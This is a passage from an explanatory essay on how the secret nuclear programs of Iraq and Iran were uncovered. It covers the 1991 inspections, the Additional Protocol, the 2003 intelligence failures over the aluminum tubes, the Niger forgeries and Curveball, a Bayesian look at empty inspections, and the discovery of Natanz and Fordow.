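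An American plane, diverted from another target, fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of it, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed the plant and a site with identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, still without knowing what either was for.

In April 1991, the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to enforce these terms. The IAEA formed an Action Team for the nuclear part, which Kelley judged to have broader rights than any disarmament inspectors since Germany in 1945. Iraq first denied having anything relevant, then declared little beyond what the IAEA already knew about.

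The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and found wrecked, empty buildings at Tuwaitha. Some had been damaged further after the bombing, and someone had spread rubble from elsewhere over them. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors photographed long rows of identical electrical cabinets and noted how much power the site had needed.

During that visit an Iraqi fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Specialists who had worked on American calutrons in the 1940s then studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs and the cabinets could each have had many uses, but together with the defector's account they pointed to calutrons.

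A second team searched for the discs, which were parts of the magnets. On 23 June soldiers refused the inspectors entry to a military compound at Abu Ghraib, and when they let them in three days later the compound was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at another compound, at Fallujah. While guards held them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy and its exposed cargo while Iraqi security men fired shots. Iraq later assembled a substitute convoy and let the inspectors examine it for two days. On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared its enrichment programs but maintained that they were peaceful.

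That claim lasted until 23 September, when inspectors entered a design center in Baghdad and found trunks of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them hours later with some missing. But some inspectors had hidden papers in their clothing, including a progress report for the first half of 1990. It identified Al Atheer, supposedly a materials research center, as the place where Iraq was to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

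The next day the team searched the program's headquarters and refused to hand over what it found. Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in the car park for four days, and the team read documents to its own headquarters by satellite telephone. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research and to the purpose of Al Atheer.

About nine years after Iraq began work on the calutrons, the defector and overhead photographs pointed to them, and inspectors confirmed them at Fallujah. Documents that inspectors found with the help of foreign intelligence then proved that Iraq meant to build weapons. Trade had provided evidence of the centrifuges much earlier, but this did not lead to an inspection until after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

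Two former senior inspection officials disagree about how much environmental sampling helped expose the program. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) counts particle analysis among the techniques that exposed it. Kelley says that it added little and that contamination at the IAEA produced several false positives, which led the agency to wrongly accuse Iraq. Judging by the dates alone, the defector, the photographs and the papers seem to have mattered more than sampling in 1991.

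### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had controlled Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. By then the IAEA Action Team had overseen the destruction of the main plants. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute, 2001) reports that the team still did not know how far Iraq had got with the bomb itself or where the centrifuge scientists had really worked.

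The Iraqi government feared what Kamel might reveal and invited the inspectors back at once. It blamed him for hiding everything and led them to a large store of documents at his chicken farm. Dillon and Baute, who both led the Action Team, thought the story unlikely but did not challenge it because they wanted Iraq to keep providing information. The farm documents and other papers that Iraq handed over gave the team an almost complete set of the program's roughly 1,570 technical reports.

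Iraq now admitted that it had set out to build an arsenal and had taken weapon design further than it had previously said. It also confirmed inspectors' suspicion that its main centrifuge center was at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. The most surprising disclosure was a "crash program", begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to make one bomb quickly using highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. Kamel himself added little about the nuclear program when IAEA officials met him in Amman, so the agency learned far more from the government's attempt to pre-empt him.

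Baute points out that inspectors had exposed most of the program before Kamel defected. But although they had a legal right to go anywhere, they had failed for four years to locate a major center in Baghdad's suburbs. Iraq had also secretly destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, which left gaps in the record that contributed to the misjudgment of 2003.

### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

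Iraq's 1988 plan called for a first weapon in 1991. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) concluded from Iraqi statements that a device made with Iraq's own enriched uranium could not have been ready before late 1992. Davis and Kay's article estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, or between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if counted from January 1991.

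These dates look early given the condition of Tarmiya. The hall was meant to hold 70 separators, but only eight were operating when the war began. One of the eight was approaching 100 milliamps for 15% to 25% of the time, while the design called for 150 milliamps for 55% of the time. Even if all eight had matched it, the plant would have produced less than 4% of its planned output. Workers had been installing about one separator a month. At that pace, the hall would not have been full until late 1995, although another 17 separators were already in assembly.

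Estimates of the planned output vary too. Davis and Kay thought that Tarmiya alone could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, while Dillon and Baute put Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat together at about 20 kilograms, enough for one bomb. They added that the output could have more than tripled if Iraq had fed the machines uranium already enriched to 4%.

Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq declared 640 grams enriched to an average of 7.2% and 685 grams enriched to 3%. Together they contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of a significant quantity.

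The crash program could have been faster because the reactor fuel was already highly enriched. But Iraq planned to enrich some of the uranium further in 50 centrifuges, and it had managed to run only one advanced centrifuge. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says Iraq would have completed the program no sooner than 1991. Inspectors counted the reactor fuel only about twice a year, so they might not have noticed a diversion for months if it happened just after a visit. After the war, inspectors found the fuel intact.

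The least certain part is how far Iraq's weapon design had advanced. Iraq insisted it had never produced engineering drawings or a realistic model of a bomb. Dillon and Baute found this hard to believe, and the IAEA chose to assume Iraq knew how to build one.

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares the Iraqi and Libyan programs, focusing more on how the two states ran them. In her account, Iraq came close to a weapon and Libya did not, but weak oversight and poor management delayed Iraq by years. That fits the slow progress at Tarmiya. Iraq could probably not have had a bomb made from its own uranium before late 1992, and even then its machines would have had to work much better than they had so far.

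### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA found thirty sites with nuclear activities in postwar Iraq, which had declared only Tuwaitha as holding nuclear material. The agency responded in 1993 with a reform plan called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and its two-year target. Part I consisted of steps that existing agreements allowed, such as taking swipe samples at places inspectors already visited. Part II required new legal rights, and these became the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997.

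The main provisions of the IAEA's Additional Protocol include trade reports, short-notice access, sampling and easier visas for inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Most of these address a weakness that Iraq had exploited or an obstacle that had hampered the IAEA.

| New duty or right | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| States describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors already there can ask to enter any of them, usually with two hours' notice. | Iraq tested calutrons in parts of Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit. |
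| States report research on enrichment and reprocessing even if it uses no nuclear material. | A state could develop machines without reporting them until uranium arrived. |
| States report uranium mines, ore-processing plants and large stocks of raw uranium. | Iraq extracted uranium at a fertilizer plant and built up a secret stock. |
| States report factories that make certain nuclear equipment, including centrifuges and calutrons, and exports of such equipment. | The IAEA had little information on what Iraq was making or buying. |
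| Inspectors can visit other places to resolve a question about a declaration, normally with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. | Only a special inspection could have taken them to Tarmiya. |
| States issue inspectors with visas valid for repeated visits over at least a year. | A state could delay a visit, or learn of it from the visa application. |

The Protocol's access rights matter partly because special inspections are so politically difficult. Kelley counts only two, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the IAEA has in practice lost the power by not using it. A request under the Protocol is more routine and doesn't amount to an accusation of cheating.

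Baute argues that with such authority the IAEA would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, but Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere. At a place like Tarmiya, inspectors would still have needed a reason to ask for access, and in 1991 that reason came from a defector and foreign intelligence. A state that hides a plant will presumably leave it out of the longer declaration too, although it must then keep more statements consistent with trade records and satellite images.

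The Protocol is also voluntary. In 2017 it had 148 signatories and was in force in 129 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The Protocol deals with nuclear material and the industry around it, so a state does not have to report work on a bomb's explosives and electronics, which was much of what Iraq was doing at Al Atheer.

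## Why did governments see weapons in Iraq in 2003 that did not exist?

Western governments underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated its weapons programs in 2002. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and that it probably held 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. The United States and Britain cited such claims when they invaded in March 2003.

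The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no such programs or stockpiles. The group, led by Charles Duelfer, concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had probably destroyed its last biological agents by 1992. The main accusation that proved true was that some Iraqi missiles could fly farther than the 150 kilometers the UN allowed.

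A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, then investigated how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces each main claim to its source.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of 81-millimeter-wide tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. Officials seized a shipment abroad, which gave analysts samples to study. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors, the spinning cylinders in gas centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center supported this conclusion, judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

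The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed that Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes for centrifuges. It thought they were for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA also thought rockets were the more likely use.

Analysts could have looked up what the tubes were for. They had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's analysts did not know this, although the Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

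The aluminum tubes that Iraq was ordering would have made poor centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but a prototype that Iraq had built before 1991 with German help could do four to five times as much enrichment work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

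Analysts also argued that Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube, even with looser tolerances.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though a few facts were hard to reconcile with this. For example, Iraq was seeking very precise tubes abroad while using cruder homemade ones in its rockets. The group blamed bureaucracy and fear, explaining that engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out the cause of the problem.

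The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and reports of uranium from Africa. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgment.

### The Niger documents

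In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported deal, but his visit did little to settle whether it existed. A former prime minister of Niger said he knew of no such contract, but also recalled a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who, he thought, had wanted to discuss yellowcake.

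In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that supposedly documented a uranium sale to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that month that they might be fake. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and they still had not checked them when President George W. Bush told Congress on 28 January 2003 that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

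The IAEA quickly identified the papers as forgeries after comparing them with genuine letters from Niger's government. The letterhead and signatures were wrong, and the supposed agreement cited an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and it found a record of Iraq turning down an offer of uranium in 2001.

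### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim about mobile biological weapons plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans question him. It passed its notes to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball described production units that moved around Iraq to evade inspectors, and said he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers.

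Before Curveball, US agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the October 2002 estimate, they stated with "high confidence" that it had them. They cited several sources for the mobile plants, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003.

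There were many warnings about Curveball. In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of a fabricator, though it still believed much of his reporting. That autumn a representative of the service handling him privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing things.

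At a heated CIA meeting in December 2002, an operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. The analyst responsible for Iraqi biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed and technically sound, and that another source supported them. The analyst won the argument, and on 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. Powell and his staff had spent days removing questionable material from the speech, but nobody had told them about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief says he warned the CIA's two most senior officials just before the speech, but both say they remember no such warning.

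After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA at first called probable biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995 and that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. It suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum.

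### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors, absent from Iraq since 1998, returned on 27 November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441, which demanded Iraq's immediate and unconditional cooperation. The IAEA again handled the nuclear work. UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, covered biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its head was Hans Blix, who had previously led the IAEA.

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that before inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, and the IAEA had carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new. UNMOVIC's teams came without notice and nearly always got in promptly. The United Nations (2003) reported that the teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

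Blix reported the results to the UN Security Council on 7 March (*4714th meeting*, 2003). Teams looking for the mobile plants had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. Inspectors had searched with ground-penetrating radar and found no underground weapons plants. Iraq had started destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the range limit.

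Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, spoke at the same meeting. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, reported that a team of centrifuge specialists had examined the rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. None of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. After three months of inspections, ElBaradei said, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

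These findings did not stop the war, which began less than two weeks later. One reason is that Blix could not declare Iraq free of weapons. His staff had long lists of materials that Iraq had once possessed and could not account for, and inspections had not shortened them. *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (UN News, 2003) reports his warning against concluding that something exists merely because nobody can account for it. US analysts had reasoned in much this way when they based their estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agents largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce more.

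Resolution 1441 also made Iraq's cooperation a separate test of compliance. Blix told the Council that Iraq had become more helpful since late January but that this was not "immediate" cooperation, so a government could accuse Iraq of a breach whatever the inspectors found. He estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months, and he asked for better information on where to look more than for extra inspectors.

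### How much should an empty inspection lower suspicion?

In a memo about the mobile plants, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows the flaw in this reasoning.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country is hiding weapons, so the odds are 9 to 1. If it is innocent, every inspection comes up empty. If it is guilty, suppose each inspection has a 10% chance of finding something and a 90% chance of finding nothing. Each empty inspection then multiplies the odds by 0.9:

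odds of guilt after n empty inspections = 9 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten inspections that find nothing, the odds of guilt are about 3 to 1, a probability of 76%. After fifty, the probability is only about 4%. The table shows how much these results depend on the chance that each inspection catches a guilty country. All the numbers are invented.

| Empty inspections | 10% chance per visit | 1% chance per visit | No chance |
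|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| 50 | 4% | 84% | 90% |
| 100 | Less than 0.1% | 77% | 90% |
| 400 | Almost zero | 14% | 90% |

The last column applies to an analyst who assumes that a guilty country hides its weapons perfectly, so inspections can't change the analyst's estimate. Even then, finding nothing should not increase suspicion, because inspectors would always find nothing in an innocent country. Suspicion can reasonably increase if a country refuses entry or destroys records.

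Most analysts would be unsure how well a guilty country hides. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is innocent, a 30% chance that it is guilty and hides perfectly, and a 60% chance that it is guilty but each inspection has a 10% chance of exposing it. A hundred inspections that find nothing practically rule out the last case. Perfect hiding is still three times as likely as innocence, so the probability of guilt settles at 75%, and more inspections of the same kind will not lower it.

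Curveball's story implied almost perfect hiding, since plants on trucks could be somewhere else whenever inspectors arrived. The formula also treats each visit as an independent test. Many of the 968 inspections in Iraq were return visits, and a trick that worked once could work again, so together they are weaker evidence than 968 independent inspections would be.

To lower suspicion further, inspectors need a different kind of evidence. The IAEA provided some when it gave a documented, innocent explanation for the tubes, the most important nuclear clue. That explanation should have lowered suspicion more than another search that found nothing.

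### Why the agencies were so sure

The WMD Commission traced the failure partly to the shock of 1991, when inspectors uncovered a much larger nuclear program in Iraq than anyone had expected. In November 1990, US agencies had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons program. Before the Gulf War, they estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents, but after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq admitted to 30,165 liters.

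Analysts resolved not to be fooled again. For some years they still acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether it had started. Over time, their reasonable suspicion that Iraq still had weapons became a presumption, and they in effect required proof of innocence. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

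Much of the evidence was also less independent than it looked. Almost all the reports on mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, and daily briefings for the president repeated claims until they seemed well established. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a program, but Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. Satellites took more than twice as many pictures of suspected weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001. Nobody explained this to the analysts, who thought the additional pictures of activity meant that activity had increased.

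British agencies made some of the same mistakes. A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found "serious flaws" in their prewar intelligence (Stinson 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). British intelligence later withdrew key claims from sources in Iraq as unreliable, including one that Iraq had recently made biological agents (Cordon 2004, *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*).

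In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis put less weight on sloppy work. He argued that Iraq's history made the belief in its weapons plausible, and that better analysis would probably have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. The WMD Commission partly agreed, saying that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past behavior would still have been wrong but much easier to defend.

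### Did politicians push the agencies?

Both official inquiries rejected the charge that politicians dictated the findings. The WMD Commission reported that every analyst it asked denied changing a judgment under political pressure. The Butler committee found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in the British government's September 2002 dossier, according to DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004). A summary published with the *Statement by Lord Butler* says the government pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits".

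The timing partly supports the analysts. In 2000, before Bush took office, US agencies were already raising their estimates because of Curveball. Intelligence services in other countries also believed that Iraq had weapons.

But asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because people rarely admit it and may not notice it. The commission also had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. It did find signs of subtler influence. The intelligence officer responsible for the region described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts expected war. The White House had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons before the agencies had written the classified estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main judgments. After the invasion, managers forced out two CIA analysts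 who had pressed for corrections.

Historians still disagree about how much the intelligence mattered to the decision to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) describes one school that emphasizes fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and another that sees the war as an effort to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the war. On the available evidence, political pressure explains the agencies' unwarranted certainty better than it explains their belief that Iraq had weapons.

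### Why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty

Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why it was hard for the country to gain by proving this. From 1991, Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal about their past programs. New admissions showed that Iraq had lied before, which made it unlikely that the UN would lift its economic sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. In a talk on the same research, Braut-Hegghammer describes how Iraqi officials disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny.

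Pauly (2025) places more of the blame on the United States. In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* of *The Art of Coercion*, he argues that Iraq was not more open mainly because it doubted that the sanctions would ever end, whatever it did.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that when Iraq's leaders finally wanted full cooperation with the inspectors, they struggled to make their subordinates comply. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work and destroy stocks. An honest defector from elsewhere in the government could therefore have reported weapons that no longer existed.

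Hussein had other reasons to be secretive. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted but also needed to look strong at home and abroad. Inspectors searching for hidden files also came close to the security services that protected him. His government had also cheated by keeping a biological weapons plant at Al Hakam after 1991 and not admitting what it was until 1995. The survey group believed he still hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

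Because Iraq destroyed weapons in secret in 1991, it also lost much of the evidence that it had disarmed. In early 2003 it gave Blix the names of people who had taken part and began digging up a disposal site, where it recovered eight complete bombs. Blix welcomed the effort but pointed out that even a full count of the destroyed bombs would not show how many Iraq had made.

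## How were Iran's secret enrichment sites found?

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, arrived in Iran on 21 February 2003 to see an unfinished enrichment plant. Iran had joined the NPT in 1970 and accepted safeguards in 1974, but it had hidden its centrifuge work from inspectors since 1985. By 2019 outsiders had also found a second plant, inside a mountain, and traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb.

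### Who found Natanz?

The public story began on 14 August 2002 at a Washington press conference by the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. Its spokesman, Jafarzadeh (2002), named two secret sites in central Iran in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*. One was at Natanz, and the other, at Arak, was a plant for heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium.

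Much of the detail was right. Jafarzadeh placed the Natanz site on an old highway 40 kilometers southeast of the city of Kashan and gave the Tehran address of a front company, Kala-Electric. He said that Iran had disguised the site as a project to control the desert, and that a deputy provincial governor who came to see it had been turned away. If that is true, the secrecy had annoyed local officials, who may then have talked about the site.

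The NCRI was wrong about the purpose of the enrichment site at Natanz. It told reporters that Iran was building a nuclear fuel production plant there, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). Jafarzadeh also said that Iran could test a bomb within several years, which it has not done. He claimed "with certainty" that Iran was among the region's largest producers of biological weapons, but there is little to support this.

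The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a Washington research group, used the NCRI's details to locate both sites and bought commercial satellite photographs of them. In December its analysts reported that the buildings at Natanz did not look like a fuel factory and that the site might be an enrichment plant, most likely one with centrifuges.

Western governments already knew about Natanz before the press conference. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, collected the evidence on the blog Arms Control Wonk in 2006. In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs had reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and Iranian purchases. He also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months earlier, which would be before the press conference. George Tenet, then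 director of the CIA, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think the agencies had been surprised. Tenet had an obvious interest in saying so after the intelligence failure in Iraq, but Hibbs wrote before the Iraq war, and ElBaradei had confirmed the timing.

Lewis believes someone leaked the discovery to the NCRI, which garbled it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the source was Israeli intelligence. Nobody has proved either account, and the NCRI may also have had its own informants.

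Even if the information was secondhand, the press conference gave ElBaradei a way to raise the subject with Iran without revealing what a government had told the IAEA. In September 2002 he asked Iran's vice president whether the media reports about the two sites were true, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran agreed to a visit in October, then delayed it until February.

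At Natanz, Iran showed ElBaradei a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings in place, and the construction site of a commercial plant for over 50,000. Building the plants in secret probably broke no rule, because Iran was still under the original 180-day rule and accepted the stricter one only on 26 February 2003. But Iran had clearly broken the rules by never reporting about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds it bought in 1991. The supplier country had confirmed the sale after repeated IAEA inquiries.

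### Kalaye Electric

The company the NCRI had named, Kalaye Electric, had a workshop in Tehran that passed as a watch factory. Iran admitted in February 2003 that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said it had not used uranium there. States did not have to declare workshops that only made parts. When the IAEA asked to take samples, Iran replied, with some justification, that it would have to allow this only under the Additional Protocol, which it had not signed.

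Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but they could not take samples until August. By then, the IAEA reported, there had been "considerable modification of the premises". Iran said it was turning a storeroom into a laboratory.

Despite the renovation, laboratories found particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Inspectors had also found highly enriched particles at the Natanz pilot plant, in samples they took before Iran put any uranium into it. Iran said the particles had come in on imported parts, which was plausible because its centrifuge technology came from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In 2005, after examining parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles. The most alarming laboratory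 result, the highly enriched uranium, was therefore probably not a sign that Iran had made bomb material.

Iran's claim that it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium had other problems. Two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride were 1.9 kilograms short, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. Centrifuge experts who visited in June judged that nobody could have reached the level of Natanz from published papers and computer simulations alone. In October Iran changed its account. The table draws on the IAEA report of November 2003 and the two before it.

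| Iran's earlier account | Evidence against it | Iran's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge development began in 1997, using published information | Experts recognized an early European design | It began in 1985, and drawings arrived through a foreign intermediary around 1987 |
| The missing uranium hexafluoride had leaked | Enriched particles at Kalaye; experts' doubts that the program had managed without tests | Scientists had used it to test centrifuges at Kalaye |
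| Iran had not experimented with making certain uranium compounds | Depleted uranium in a sample that should have held only natural uranium | It had made practically all the important ones between 1981 and 1993 |
| No laser work had involved enrichment | Media reports, followed by IAEA questions and visits | Iran had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment in 2000 |

The laser plant shows how a correct tip can look like a false alarm. In May 2003 the IAEA asked about two sites near the town of Hashtgerd that had appeared in public reports. When inspectors got in three months later, one site was used mainly for agricultural research. At the other, Lashkar Ab'ad, they saw lasers but no enrichment work. Iran later admitted that it had enriched uranium there with lasers until early 2003 and had dismantled the equipment in May, the month the IAEA first asked. In October inspectors followed up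 another public report, about an industrial complex at Kolahdouz in western Tehran, and saw nothing connected with enrichment.

Kalaye was an ordinary workshop in a large city, so satellites would have been unlikely to pick it out, and inspectors would have had no reason to take samples there if nobody had named it. Samples, a discrepancy in the accounts and the judgment of engineers were also needed to establish that Iran had used uranium there.

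The public tip-off came about 17 years after Iran started its centrifuge program, but only about two years after construction began at Natanz, by the NCRI's account. The IAEA still didn't know the program's purpose in November 2003. It reported that it had no evidence linking the newly disclosed work to nuclear weapons, but that ruling out a link would take time because of Iran's record of concealment.

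### Fordow

Once inspectors were visiting Natanz, Iran could not easily make bomb material there unnoticed. An official explained in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that a second secret plant was the obvious alternative, so American and allied intelligence agencies spent years looking for one.

In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near the city of Qom, according to Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). Iraq had avoided this kind of clue by leaving its plant at Tarmiya without air defenses. The battery suggested that Iran was protecting something there, but some analysts warned that it could be a decoy. A security consultant in Paris told Time that the doubts faded as European and American agencies pooled their intelligence,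 including information from infiltrated Iranian computers. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, confirmed that there had been covert operations in the area but would not describe them.

The United States reached high confidence that the site was an enrichment plant only in 2009, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*. Until then it kept the discovery from the public. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said one reason for waiting was "to ensure that our conclusions about its purpose were right" (Gilmore 2009, *Gates*). Waiting was sensible after the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, but for about three years the governments did not give the IAEA the evidence it needed to investigate.

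On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a new pilot enrichment plant. Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the agency a detailed briefing, and on 25 September their leaders announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh.

Iran's reason for writing when it did is uncertain. An official at the White House briefing said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret. But the intelligence agencies, which drafted that part of the government's written answers, wrote "We do not know" about the reason. Inter Press Service suggested that Iran had built the plant as a hedge against an American attack and declared it when an attack seemed less likely.

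Inspectors visited the plant, called Fordow, on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2009) records that they saw every area and found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, though Iran had not yet installed any. The layout matched the design information that governments had supplied. Iran said no uranium had arrived. If so, samples could not have exposed Fordow at this stage. Governments had found the plant through intelligence before it could operate, but inspectors had to go inside to check that intelligence.

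American officials argued that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Iran said Fordow was a backup to keep enriching if someone bombed Natanz. The attacks of 2025 showed that Iran had reason to fear this, but the plant could have served both as a backup and as a source of bomb material.

### When did Iran have to declare it?

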